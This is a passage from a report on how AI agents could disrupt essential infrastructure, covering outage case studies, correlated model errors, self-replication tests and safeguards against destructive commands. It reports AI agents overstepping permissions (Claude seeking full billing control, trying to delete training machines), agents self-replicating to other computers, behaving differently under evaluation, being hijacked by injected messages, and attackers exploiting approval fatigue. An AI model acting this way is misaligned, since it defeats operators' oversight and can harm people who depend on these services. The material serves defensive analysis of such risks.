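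A Polish minister said the attacks disclosed in January had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. This seems to conflict with CERT Polska's finding that losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the grid. The minister's figure matches the number of customers served by the large heating plant, so the minister may have meant a loss of heat. Attackers whom officials later linked to Russia's Federal Security Service reached the operational technology (OT) at more than 30 sites, but no customer lost service.

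### What stands between the office and the equipment

Network separation is the first safeguard that should stop an office computer's failure from affecting a pump. Ideally, a utility runs its OT on a separate network with only a few guarded connections to the office. Polish grid operators typically go further and exchange messages with a wind farm only over a serial link, a simple connection that carries little besides control messages. CERT Polska says this makes it harder for attackers to use a compromised wind farm against the grid operator.

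The attackers reached the smaller heating plant by a different path, through a private mobile network that it shared with a wind farm. A grid operator managed the network, which was configured so that any device could contact any other. The two sites otherwise had no direct relationship, so an engineer at the plant would have had little reason to worry about the wind farm's security. CERT Polska found the same configuration at other Polish organisations and believes it is widespread abroad.

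Utilities also weaken this separation for convenience. Hammer describes operators who check a plant from home, suppliers who log in from another state, and transformers that send measurements of their oil to the manufacturer's website. A plant can send measurements to a cloud service without letting commands in, and some operators install hardware that can carry data only outwards, but a remote login has to work in both directions. Dragos found poor separation in most of its assessments, which suggests that many utilities already rely on a weaker barrier than they think.

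**Independent safety systems** act when the ordinary controls fail. In a substation, protection relays detect an electrical fault and isolate it. In a pipeline, a relief valve can open when the pressure gets too high. These systems work best when they share nothing with the system they protect. A purely mechanical valve, for example, can't receive commands. But many modern relays are computers on the same network as everything else. In two cases in Poland, the attackers disabled devices that combine protection with control. Electricity kept flowing because a relay is needed only during a fault, but a fault that day might have done more damage than usual.

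Physical limits and reserves also restrict what a command can do. In January 2024, attackers got into a control screen at Muleshoe, Texas, and a water tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes, according to Hammer. Overfilling the tank wasted water but could do little else. Stored water kept Braham supplied while its pump was off. But reserves run out, and a company that trims them to save money has less time to repair its computers before customers notice.

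The last resort is to run the equipment by hand. Workers did this in Braham and, in November 2023, near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, when attackers got into the controller of a station that pumps water to two townships. Manual operation requires people nearby who know how to do it. Substations like the Polish ones normally have no staff on site, and Hammer says that remote connections let two people run a plant that used to need six. Two people can probably run one pumping station by hand, but not five at the same time.

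### Stopping a pipeline that still works

Colonial Pipeline carries about 100 million gallons of fuel a day, roughly 45% of what the American East Coast uses. On 7 May 2021 the company found ransomware, which encrypts data and demands payment to unlock it, on its IT systems. A control-room supervisor ordered a shutdown, and the pipeline didn't restart until 12 May. A senator said at a hearing a month later that nearly 16,000 petrol stations had run out of fuel. The company's chief executive testified that investigators had found no evidence that the attackers had reached the operational technology, the systems that control the pipeline itself.

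Blount said the company shut down the working pipeline because nobody could tell at the time how far the attackers had got (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, 2022). He said that even a 1% chance that they were in the OT justified a shutdown. The company also sent people to drive along the pipeline and look for physical damage, because it didn't know whether this was only a cyberattack.

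Three people briefed on the matter gave CNN another reason for the shutdown, according to Jalopnik's *The Colonial Pipeline Was Fine, But Its Owner Shut It Down*. They said the attack had compromised the billing system and the company feared it wouldn't know how much to charge for the fuel. A spokesperson replied that Colonial had taken systems offline to contain the threat, which neither confirms nor denies the claim about billing. According to E&E News' *Colonial touts cyber ‘best practices.’ It was still hacked*, the company's explanations left basic questions open.

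Blount's reason, which he gave under oath, seems enough to explain the decision to stop the pipeline, but it doesn't explain how long the shutdown lasted. He also testified that the company spent the first week restoring the critical IT systems it needed to restart the pipeline safely. Colonial evidently depended on its IT to run the pipeline, whatever part billing played in the shutdown.

Gas pipeline companies can often work around lost scheduling, but running a pipeline is dangerous when staff can't see what is happening in it. In 2018, an attack took out a Latitude Technologies service that pipeline companies used for scheduling. At least four of them told customers to switch to other systems for a while, and the gas kept flowing, according to Argus Media's *Ransomware halts Colonial Pipeline operations*. In February 2020, ransomware spread from a gas operator's office network into its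 control network and encrypted the screens that staff used to watch the process. Hammer cites CISA's finding that the operator never lost control. The operator still shut the pipeline for about two days because staff could no longer see what was happening.

Colonial ran small parts of the pipeline by hand. It considered running the whole pipeline that way but decided repairing the IT would be quicker. Blount told the senators that many of the people who used to operate such infrastructure manually "are retiring or they are gone", and that Colonial was fortunate to still have some of them.

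Luczak's *PHMSA Issues $1MM Proposed Civil Penalty to Colonial Pipeline* reports that in May 2022 the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration proposed a penalty of $986,400, alleging that Colonial had not planned properly for manual operation and that this had contributed to the national impact of the shutdown. The law firm Vinson & Elkins objected in *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually* that pushing an operator into manual operation might not serve safety, which is the purpose of the rules. That objection is fair during an emergency, when a hasty restart could cause a spill, but it is weaker against planning and practising beforehand.

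Fuel reserves and public behaviour also affected how much harm the shutdown did. Demand for fuel was already rising as the pandemic eased, and S&P Global (2021) expected petrol stocks in the Northeast to fall below their five-year lows. Drivers who feared a shortage bought more than they needed, and Blount described people filling rubbish bags with petrol. The extra buying probably emptied some stations that would otherwise have lasted until the restart.

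### When the service is a computer system

Failures on the digital route have no manual fallback, such as working a pump by hand. Early on 18 September 2025, Optus, Australia's second-largest telecoms company, had an upgrade done to a firewall, a device that filters network traffic. For almost 14 hours afterwards, most calls to triple zero, the emergency number, failed in the affected areas. Michael West Media's *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* reports that 455 of 605 calls failed.

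Optus commissioned a review from Kerry Schott, an experienced executive, which found at least ten mistakes. Her findings, as reported by RNZ (2025) and others, describe roughly this sequence:

1. The engineers planned the upgrade weeks ahead and rated it as low risk.
2. Optus gave incorrect instructions to its contractor, Nokia.
3. Nokia chose the wrong procedure, and three of its engineers reviewed and approved it.
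4. The procedure shut down important equipment without redirecting the calls that passed through it.
5. Ordinary calls found another path through the network, but emergency calls did not.
6. The operations centre received early alerts and gave them only cursory attention.

Optus and Nokia took about 13 hours to learn of the problem. Ordinary calls still worked, which may have made it harder to notice. A phone that can't place an emergency call on its own network is supposed to use a rival's, but this fallback also failed for many callers. TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society, quotes Schott's warning that the flaw could affect the entire industry.

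Early reports linked the outage to four deaths, according to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*. ChannelNews' *Optus Outsourcing Blamed For Loss of Control In Deadly Triple Zero Outage* gives a later figure of two. The link doesn't prove that an ambulance would have saved either person. Still, ordinary maintenance by people who had permission to do it plausibly did more harm than any of the agent accidents described earlier.

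Hospitals depend on data in a similar way. On 3 June 2024, ransomware hit Synnovis, a company that tests blood and other samples for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025) reports delays to more than 11,000 outpatient appointments and planned procedures. One patient died unexpectedly during the disruption. The BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* (2025) reports that the hospital trust's review found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result.

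The patient might have died anyway, and the review didn't claim that the attack was the sole cause. But this death is much better documented than is usual after a cyberattack, because hospitals routinely investigate unexpected deaths. The attack probably did other harm that is harder to trace. BOOM's *UK Hospital Cyberattack Leads To Patient Death And Major Service Disruption* cites a Health Service Journal count of nearly 600 patient care incidents linked to the attack.

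Synnovis could still test some samples, though more slowly. Paper forms and telephone calls can keep a hospital running, but they are slower than the computers they replace, and the delay itself harms some patients.

### Comparing the damage in customer-hours

A common measure for comparing outages is customer-hours, the number of customers affected multiplied by the hours they were without service. A two-hour power cut for 1,000 customers comes to 2,000 customer-hours. The table shows this figure for one case from each route.

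| Case | People counted | Hours | Customer-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | 225,000 customers | 1 to 6 | 225,000 to 1.35 million |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | 50 million people supplied | about 130 | 6.5 billion |
| Optus, 2025 | 455 failed calls | 14 | 6,370 |

OT Security Notes (2026) reports that the outages in Ukraine lasted between one and six hours. An electricity customer is usually a household or a business, so the number of people who lost power was higher than the number of customers.

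Read literally, the Colonial figure makes the shutdown almost 5,000 times as bad as the worst estimate for Ukraine, which is absurd because most of those 50 million people could still buy petrol or already had some in the tank. If one in a hundred went without fuel for the whole period, the total would fall to 65 million, still about 48 times the top figure for Ukraine. Even that comparison counts an hour without petrol, which is a nuisance to most drivers, the same as an hour without electricity, which can leave a home cold and dark in a Ukrainian December.

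The Optus figure errs in the other direction, by understating the harm. Even on the generous assumption that each failed call represents one person without service for the full 14 hours, the outage is by far the smallest of the three. Yet it is the only one that these accounts link to deaths. Its size depends mostly on who is counted. If the figure included everyone who would have been unable to get through had they needed an ambulance, every 100,000 people would add 1.4 million customer-hours, slightly more than the top figure for Ukraine.

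Customer-hours also don't measure damage to equipment. The Polish attacks score zero because no customer lost service, although SecurityWeek reports that some of the industrial devices were permanently damaged. Whether this counts as lasting physical damage is debatable, since the devices were mostly small controllers and network equipment, which a utility can replace far more easily than a turbine. If the attackers had cut off the large plant's half a million customers for one day, the score would have been 12 million customer-hours. One piece of security software made the difference between those two scores, so customer-hours are not much use for judging how dangerous an attack was.

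The measure is still useful for comparing similar outages, such as two power cuts in the same season. For anything else, it seems better to report the deaths, the damaged equipment and the length of the outage separately. The Ukrainian blackout clearly meets this report's definition of serious damage. The Colonial shutdown probably does too, since it left many people unable to buy fuel for days. The Optus and Synnovis failures meet it if one accepts that they contributed to the deaths.

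### What an agent with ordinary permissions could stop

An agent with only ordinary IT and cloud permissions, and no access to OT, could still cause a failure by the digital route. If it administers the network behind an emergency number or the database behind a hospital's blood tests, one wrong change could be enough, provided there is no working fallback. The water company considered giving its agent a network role that reached a single resource. That role would allow much the same kind of mistake that the engineers made at Optus, which required no malice, hacking or understanding of any physical process.

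An agent could also start a failure by the indirect route, but a person would usually have to complete it by deciding to stop the equipment. Suppose the water company's agent deletes the billing database. If the staff know what happened, they can keep the pumps running and send the bills late. If they find several systems gone with no explanation, they may suspect an intruder and shut down as a precaution, as Colonial did. Staff at the Polish plant mistook an attack for a contractor's error, so staff elsewhere could plausibly mistake an agent's error for an attack. If the agent hasn't also deleted them, clear records of its actions would help staff identify the cause.

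The harm also depends on what the agent destroys. Losing water-quality records could be worse than losing billing records, because a company that can't show that its water is safe might have to tell people to boil it. A utility could switch off each of its IT systems for an hour in a planned exercise to find out, fairly cheaply, which failures would force it to stop operating.

The direct route normally requires access to OT, and network separation keeps an agent out only if the networks are actually separate. Claude found the connection between the two networks in Monterrey without anyone asking it to look for industrial systems. Access alone isn't enough to cause serious damage. An intruder can overflow a tank with very little knowledge, but the attackers in Poland studied a plant for a week and still didn't interrupt anyone's heating. An agent that reached OT by accident would know even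 less about the process. It could still stop a machine, but staff on site would have a good chance of restarting it.

Smart electricity meters are an exception. Hammer points out that most modern meters contain a switch that the utility can open from a central server, which it uses to disconnect customers who move or don't pay. Nobody has documented a malicious mass disconnection in the United States. But an agent allowed to administer that server could cut off customers' power without any knowledge of turbines or substations, and whoever assigns its permissions may well take the server for ordinary IT.

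## How damage could spread to many operators and last

When an agent destroys something at one water company, customers of other companies are normally unaffected, because each company has its own accounts, network and staff. A key to one company's cloud account doesn't work in another's. In 2015, attackers in Ukraine had to break into three electricity distributors to cut off the customers of all three. Repair also limits how long the damage lasts, since the cause has usually stopped by the time staff start fixing the system. Neighbouring operators can often lend crews or equipment because they aren't dealing with the same failure.

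Four things could remove these limits. Operators may share a supplier whose fault reaches all of them. They may rely on the same AI model, which may make the same mistake everywhere. Many agents may act together against several operators. New damage may also occur faster than staff can repair it. Shared suppliers have already caused very large failures without AI agents, but there is much less evidence for the other three.

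### One faulty update and eight million computers

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers and regularly downloads new rules for spotting attacks. On 19 July 2024, one download made more than 8 million Windows computers crash and restart repeatedly (TechTarget, *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*). The failure disrupted airlines, banks and health services around the world (Cybersecurity Help, *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages*).

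The cause was a small error in counting. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) gives this sequence:

1. In February 2024 the company released a version of its software with a new type of rule. The definition of the rule listed 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20.
2. Testing didn't reveal the mismatch, because every test rule accepted any value in the 21st place. The first rules that went to customers did the same.
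3. On 19 July the company issued a rule that required a particular value in the 21st place. The program that checks new rules assumed that all 21 would be there, and approved it.
4. Customers' computers looked for a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike had not released the rule in stages. It now sends new rules to a small group of computers first and lets customers choose when to receive them. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*, computers running Linux or macOS were unaffected because they don't use the file involved. An organisation with a mixture of systems therefore kept some of them running.

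Recovery took days. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of its Windows installations online was more than 97% of the previous week's level by 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July. These figures somewhat overstate the recovery because they include computers that never crashed. A computer that keeps crashing often can't download a repair, so staff had to fix many of them by hand.

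Parametrix, a company that models and insures cloud outages, estimated that month that the failure had cost the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, $5.4 billion in direct losses. The estimate leaves out Microsoft, smaller companies and the rest of the world, so the total was presumably higher. It also comes from a model, not audited losses, and reflects little of the harm to patients or stranded passengers.

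### A database without an address

The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 lasted about 14 and a half hours. It began in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services rely on, and affected most services in Northern Virginia, AWS's most popular region, according to InfoQ (2025).

Computers find DynamoDB by looking up its address in a directory. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that three copies of a program, each in a separate location, keep this directory up to date, so that the failure of one copy shouldn't matter. That night one copy fell far behind and wrote an old list of addresses over a newer one. Another copy, which was clearing out old lists, then deleted this one even though it was now in use. This left DynamoDB with no address in the directory, and the program could not repair the entry.

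Engineers restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours, but the rest of the region took another 12 hours to recover. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost track of many of them, and when it tried to catch up, its requests expired faster than it could complete them. AWS had no established procedure for this. Later, automatic health checks removed working equipment from service until engineers turned off the automatic removals. Engineers restored the last affected data-analysis systems on the morning of 21 October, more than a day after the outage began.

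The messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. Callers to organisations that ran their call centres on AWS heard busy tones or silence. Some customers in other regions couldn't sign in to the control plane, because part of the sign-in system depended on Northern Virginia. But servers that were already running stayed up, and customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use them. An operator with spare capacity already running elsewhere might have had few problems.

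Neither company blames an AI agent for its outage. The two outages show how far one faulty change at a supplier can spread, whether or not an agent makes it. An agent has caused this kind of harm on a much smaller scale, when the PocketOS deletion left several car rental companies without their bookings. Predicting that an agent will make such a change at a supplier that utilities depend on is an extrapolation. A large supplier would presumably test an agent's changes as it tests an engineer's, though CrowdStrike's faulty rule also went through automated checks.

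### AI and the grid depend on each other

In a January 2024 paper, Pendleton and colleagues worried that essential systems were concentrated at a few cloud companies. In their December 2026 paper, they add that AI and infrastructure now depend on each other. They think AI is becoming essential to managing the power grid, transport and communications, while AI needs data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications. They also expect AI to replace human labour gradually, which leaves people fewer chances to step in.

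This could prolong an outage. Suppose a storm cuts power across a region, and the grid company uses a cloud-based agent to decide where to send repair crews. If the storm also cuts the line to the data centre, the company loses the agent during the repairs. Dispatchers can plan the repairs themselves if they still know how, as a few of Colonial's older staff knew how to run a pipeline by hand. Data centres have generators for short power cuts, so the problem would mostly arise in long ones, or when communications fail too.

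The paper is about AI in general, which includes much simpler software than agents. It supports the claim that infrastructure is coming to rely on AI, but it is weaker evidence that agents could already stop a grid.

### The arithmetic of shared failures

A common-cause failure happens when several systems fail at once because they share a component, a supplier or a flaw. Engineers worry about it because spare systems can fail for the same reason as the systems they back up. The three copies of AWS's directory program were in separate locations, but they ran the same software on the same directory, and two of them caused the outage by interfering with each other.

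The beta-factor model is a simple way to estimate the risk. Let Q be the chance that any one system fails in a year, and let β (beta) be the share of its failures that come from a cause that strikes every system at once. The chance that all n systems fail is then roughly

βQ + [(1 − β)Q]ⁿ

The first term is the shared cause. The second is the chance that every system fails separately in the same year.

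If 20 operators each have a 1% chance of failure in a year and their failures are independent (β = 0), the chance that all 20 fail in the same year is 0.01²⁰, which is practically nil. Five or more would fail in the same year only about once in 700,000 years. If one tenth of failures are shared by all 20 operators (β = 0.1), the chance that they all fail together rises to 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.1% a year.

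| Share of failures with a common cause | All 20 operators fail together |
|---|---|
| None | practically never |
| 1% | once in 10,000 years |
| 10% | once in 1,000 years |
| 50% | once in 200 years |

The average number of failures is 0.2 a year in every row. In this model, a shared cause makes operators fail on the same day, when nobody has crews to lend, but it doesn't make them fail more often. An operator that looks only at its own record would see no difference between the rows.

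The model is crude. In it, a shared cause affects every operator, but the CrowdStrike update did not affect computers running Linux or macOS. The model also leaves out whether customers lose service when an operator's computers fail. Its main weakness is that the result depends almost entirely on β, and nobody knows the value of β for AI agents.

### Whether language models make the same mistakes

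A high β would be plausible if agents built on different models tended to go wrong in the same situations. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. A utility that buys its second agent from a different vendor may therefore get less protection than it expects.

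Models from different companies also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found an average correlation between their errors of 0.77, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together perfectly. Among human forecasters, the correlation is usually between 0.1 and 0.3.

Answering questions is very different from administering servers, and the multiple-choice format can itself affect results. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Beyond differences in overall skill, the strongest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended mostly on one small model. So some apparent agreement between models may have nothing to do with shared beliefs.

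Two lines of research do cover agents. The first began with a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes how 27 programmers at two universities each wrote the same program without talking to one another. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, which weakened the hope that a majority vote among them would almost never be wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs that five coding agents wrote using 23 models, and also found many shared failures. Since human programmers also share mistakes, AI would add to the risk only if its mistakes overlap more than theirs.

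The other line of research uses simulated financial markets. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies made more closely correlated errors than two weak models from the same company. The paper leaves open whether this would hold outside finance. None of these studies had agents maintain servers or equipment.

However, the same model can succeed at a task in some runs and fail in others under the same conditions, because chance affects each choice it makes (*Capable but Unreliable*, 2026). Mythos 5 likewise overstepped in only some of its runs of the British hacking exercise. A flaw in a shared model would therefore tend to raise every agent's chance of an accident without making all the accidents happen on the same day. If the flaw gave each of the 20 operators a 5% chance of an accident per day, one operator would have an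 accident on a typical first day, and the other 19 could switch their agents off if they heard about it in time.

An attacker could remove much of that protection. Someone who finds a message that hijacks one agent can send it the same morning to every operator that uses the same product, and resend it wherever it fails. This seems the most worrying consequence of a shared model, though there is no public record of it happening to several operators of essential services.

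No group of agents has attacked several utilities together. OpenAI's agents worked together on a large scale against Hugging Face, but they attacked only one company. Officials suspected that a hostile government, not agents acting on their own, was behind the July 2026 attacks on American water systems.

### What recovery needs

An outage lasts until the slowest repair is finished. Even when nobody interferes, an operator needs at least four things to recover, and an agent that kept acting could delay most of them.

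- **Clean backups.** Staff need copies from before the damage, in a place that the agent's credentials can't reach. An agent that has gone unnoticed for weeks may have spoiled the recent copies, which would leave the operator with old ones, as PocketOS was until Railway found its data.
- **A way to sign in.** Engineers can't repair systems that don't recognise them. During the AWS outage some customers couldn't sign in, and a faulty account check also locked legitimate users out of the support centre. In Poland the attackers changed the controllers' passwords.
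- **Staff.** The CrowdStrike failure needed many hands at once. IST (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, calls the people who defend critical infrastructure on the front line often "cyber-poor". A small water company may have one person who can rebuild its servers, or only a contractor who has 30 other customers.
- **Spare equipment.** A backup can't repair a burnt-out motor. Large power transformers are the worst case, because manufacturers often need more than a year to deliver one.

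Suppose an agent has deleted all twelve of the water company's cloud resources, and the staff can rebuild one every half hour. Rebuilding would take six hours if the agent had stopped. But if it still has a working credential and deletes each resource as soon as it reappears, the staff can't finish until they cut off its access. If they need two days to find every credential it holds, the outage lasts 54 hours, including six for rebuilding.

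No public case from 2025 or 2026 shows an agent undoing its victim's repairs in this way. The human attackers at the smaller Polish heating plant came closer, as they were still in the network when staff began repairs. SC Media's opinion piece *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later* predicts that organisations will soon have to recover 20 times a day. The recorded incidents come nowhere near that rate, but the piece's advice to keep recovery data in a form that nobody can alter is still sensible.

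### Agents that copy themselves

An agent that runs in one place is fairly simple to stop. The company can shut down the program, cancel its credentials or ask the model's provider to refuse its requests. An agent that had copied itself to other computers would be harder to stop, because somebody would have to find and disable every copy.

AISI breaks self-replication into smaller skills and tests them separately, such as renting computing power or passing a financial service's identity checks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of these tests. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at the early steps, such as getting money and computing power, and worse at installing a copy and keeping it running. AISI stresses that the tests are simplified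 and that models were then "unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". AISI had announced no newer result in its list of publications by late October 2026.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole sequence in May. The agent had to break into another computer, install a language model there with the software that turns it into an agent, and get the copy to answer requests.

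| Model | Released | Working copies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 runs |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 |

The table leaves out runs in which the model refused, and GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time. The Claude and GPT models installed Qwen, an open-weight model, rather than copying themselves, because their own files stay on their companies' computers. A small version of Qwen copied itself in 16 of 48 runs. In a separate demonstration, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

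This is a large advance on AISI's results from 2025, but the caveat about real conditions still applies. Each target had one easy flaw and no defences, and the researchers had told the agents to replicate, so the study measured whether models can do this, not whether they would choose to. Every target also had the kind of powerful processor that language models need. Billing servers and pump controllers normally don't, so an agent that broke into a water company could damage those machines but probably couldn't run on them. It would have to run on rented or stolen computers elsewhere and reach the company over the internet. The company could cut off that access by disconnecting, if it can run the pumps offline.

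## Safeguards that stop or reverse a destructive command

Suppose the water company's agent decides to delete the billing database. Its account may lack permission, a person may refuse the request, or a lock may make the control plane reject it. If the company makes changes to one system at a time, the damage may stay small. A monitoring program may halt the agent before it goes further, and the company may be able to restore the records from a backup. The deletion does lasting harm only if every one of these safeguards is missing or fails.

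### Permissions and separate accounts

Least privilege, the rule that an account gets only the permissions its task needs, is probably the strongest safeguard because it doesn't depend on anyone paying attention. The control plane blocks a command outside the agent's role whether the agent is mistaken, hijacked or overstepping. Separate accounts for test and live systems extend the rule, so that a key to the test system doesn't work on the live one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend making credentials expire when the job is done and barring agents from changing their own permissions.

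The main drawback of narrow roles is the staff time they take. Someone has to work out what access each task needs and revise the role when the task changes. A role that is too narrow can stop the agent overnight, when staff may not be available to fix it. Agents can also try to grant more access than a task needs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal request for read-only access to billing. Claude tried to grant a role with full control of the account, and an automatic check caught it.

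Weaker versions of the rule often fail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and found that flaws in the software around the model contributed to 218 of them. Many products block commands by their wording, but an agent may achieve the same effect with a different command. Sandboxes are harder to get around, but they also block legitimate work, and users who tire of the interruptions switch them off. A cloud role restricts the operation itself, however the command is worded, but it doesn't help if the agent can access a more powerful key.

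### Why people approve dangerous requests

Human approval is a second barrier because it can stop an action that the agent's role allows, but people approve nearly every request. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accept 97% of its permission requests, up from the 93% it gave earlier in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests turned off.

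A high acceptance rate is weak evidence by itself, because most requests are harmless. An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence. In it, 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work, and partway through each session the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

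The testers weren't working on their own systems, so they had less to lose than an engineer at a utility. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because it was replacing the requests with an automatic check. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline over a session, and other sources describe the same thing, which researchers call approval fatigue. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time.

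Even an alert reviewer may lack the facts needed to judge a request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient and the filename is unremarkable, but the file contains the raw invoices. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests of this general kind, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens.

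| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's original limits and a log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Only 20 people used each screen, so the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The overall improvement is large, but people took about twice as long per decision. Those using the best screen still let through nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

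The person approving a command also needs information that doesn't come from the agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a human in the loop helps only if they can independently see what is happening. An engineer who approves "delete unused test volume" based only on the agent's description is trusting the judgement that the approval is meant to check. Hossain and colleagues' screen relied on a record of what the agent had done rather than on the agent's description.

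### Saving approval for what nobody can undo

If reviewers can't give every action their full attention, it makes sense to focus on the irreversible ones. A wrongly approved restart causes a few minutes of disruption, while a wrongly approved deletion may destroy records permanently. Suppose the water company's agent makes 200 changes a day, four of them irreversible. At 33 seconds each, checking all 200 takes 110 minutes, while checking only the four takes a little over two. An engineer could even spend ten minutes on each of the four and finish in 40 minutes.

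Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for 25 requests and then gets steadily worse. When the agent sent every action for approval, the reviewer approved 57% of the dangerous ones. When it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. Turan assumed the fatigue, so the simulation can't show that real people behave this way, but the decline among Anthropic's testers suggests that they do. An attacker could exploit this fatigue by hiding one harmful request among many dull ones. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to do this.

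Some evidence suggests that people look harder at requests that seem important. When Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, though they may be asking for changes rather than catching dangers.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives reason not to expect too much from reducing the number of approval requests, since fewer requests didn't make its participants more careful. People without a software background supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Those who reviewed each action individually blocked about 60% of the seven. Another group set rules in advance and saw only 11 requests on average, but blocked about 40%. They had set most of their rules to "ask", and usually agreed when the assistant asked. However, 18 requests may be too few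 to tire anyone, and the requests the second group saw weren't limited to irreversible actions.

The six agencies' guidance fits this evidence fairly well. It calls for approval where an error would be serious, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records, and says the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need it. The hard part is knowing which actions are irreversible, because a volume can look disposable to someone who has forgotten that it holds the backups.

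Automatic checks can block most of the remaining dangerous commands. In Anthropic's experiment, the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. An earlier version did slightly worse on real cases in which Claude had overstepped, missing 17% of 52. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

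### Locks, delays and staged changes

A deletion lock or a delay gives people time to reconsider. With a delay such as Railway's 48 hours, the resource stops working immediately, but the provider keeps the data until the period ends. The drawbacks of both safeguards are small. The company pays for some storage it no longer wants, and routine cleanup takes an extra step.

A lock is little use if the agent's account can switch it off. A delay fails when nobody notices in time, which is more likely with old archives than with a database that customers use every day. Neither helps against overwriting. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could assess the harm, 44% involved overwriting or corrupting files and 39% involved deletion. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% ended in at least partly permanent loss, though people are probably more likely to report the bad ones.

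Zhong and colleagues built a file system that also handles overwriting. It holds all of an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them, and the agent can inspect and undo its own work. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, the system worked as well as the usual arrangement. This approach suits files, but a company can't hold every customer payment until an engineer has reviewed the agent's work, and nobody can open a valve provisionally.

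### Gradual rollout

A company that changes one server and waits before changing the rest will lose only that server to a bad command. It can also expand the agent's access gradually, starting it on a test system with few permissions and granting more as its record improves.

Testing a change first delays it, which can be dangerous when the change fixes a security flaw that attackers are already using. Some systems also can't be tested in part. The water company, for example, has one shared network, so it can't try a new setting on a small section. A trial may also miss the fault. CrowdStrike's mismatch went unnoticed in customers' computers for months before a new rule triggered it. The six agencies warn that agents may behave differently when someone is evaluating them, so a good record on the test system is weaker evidence than it appears.

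### Monitoring with an automatic stop

A monitoring program can suspend an agent that does something unusual, such as requesting dozens of deletions in a minute. Similarly, if Claude Code's automatic check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent must ask its user how to proceed. If no user is present, the program shuts the agent down. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill programs in about 2,000 groups and delete the machines that were training other models, but the check flagged the commands before they ran.

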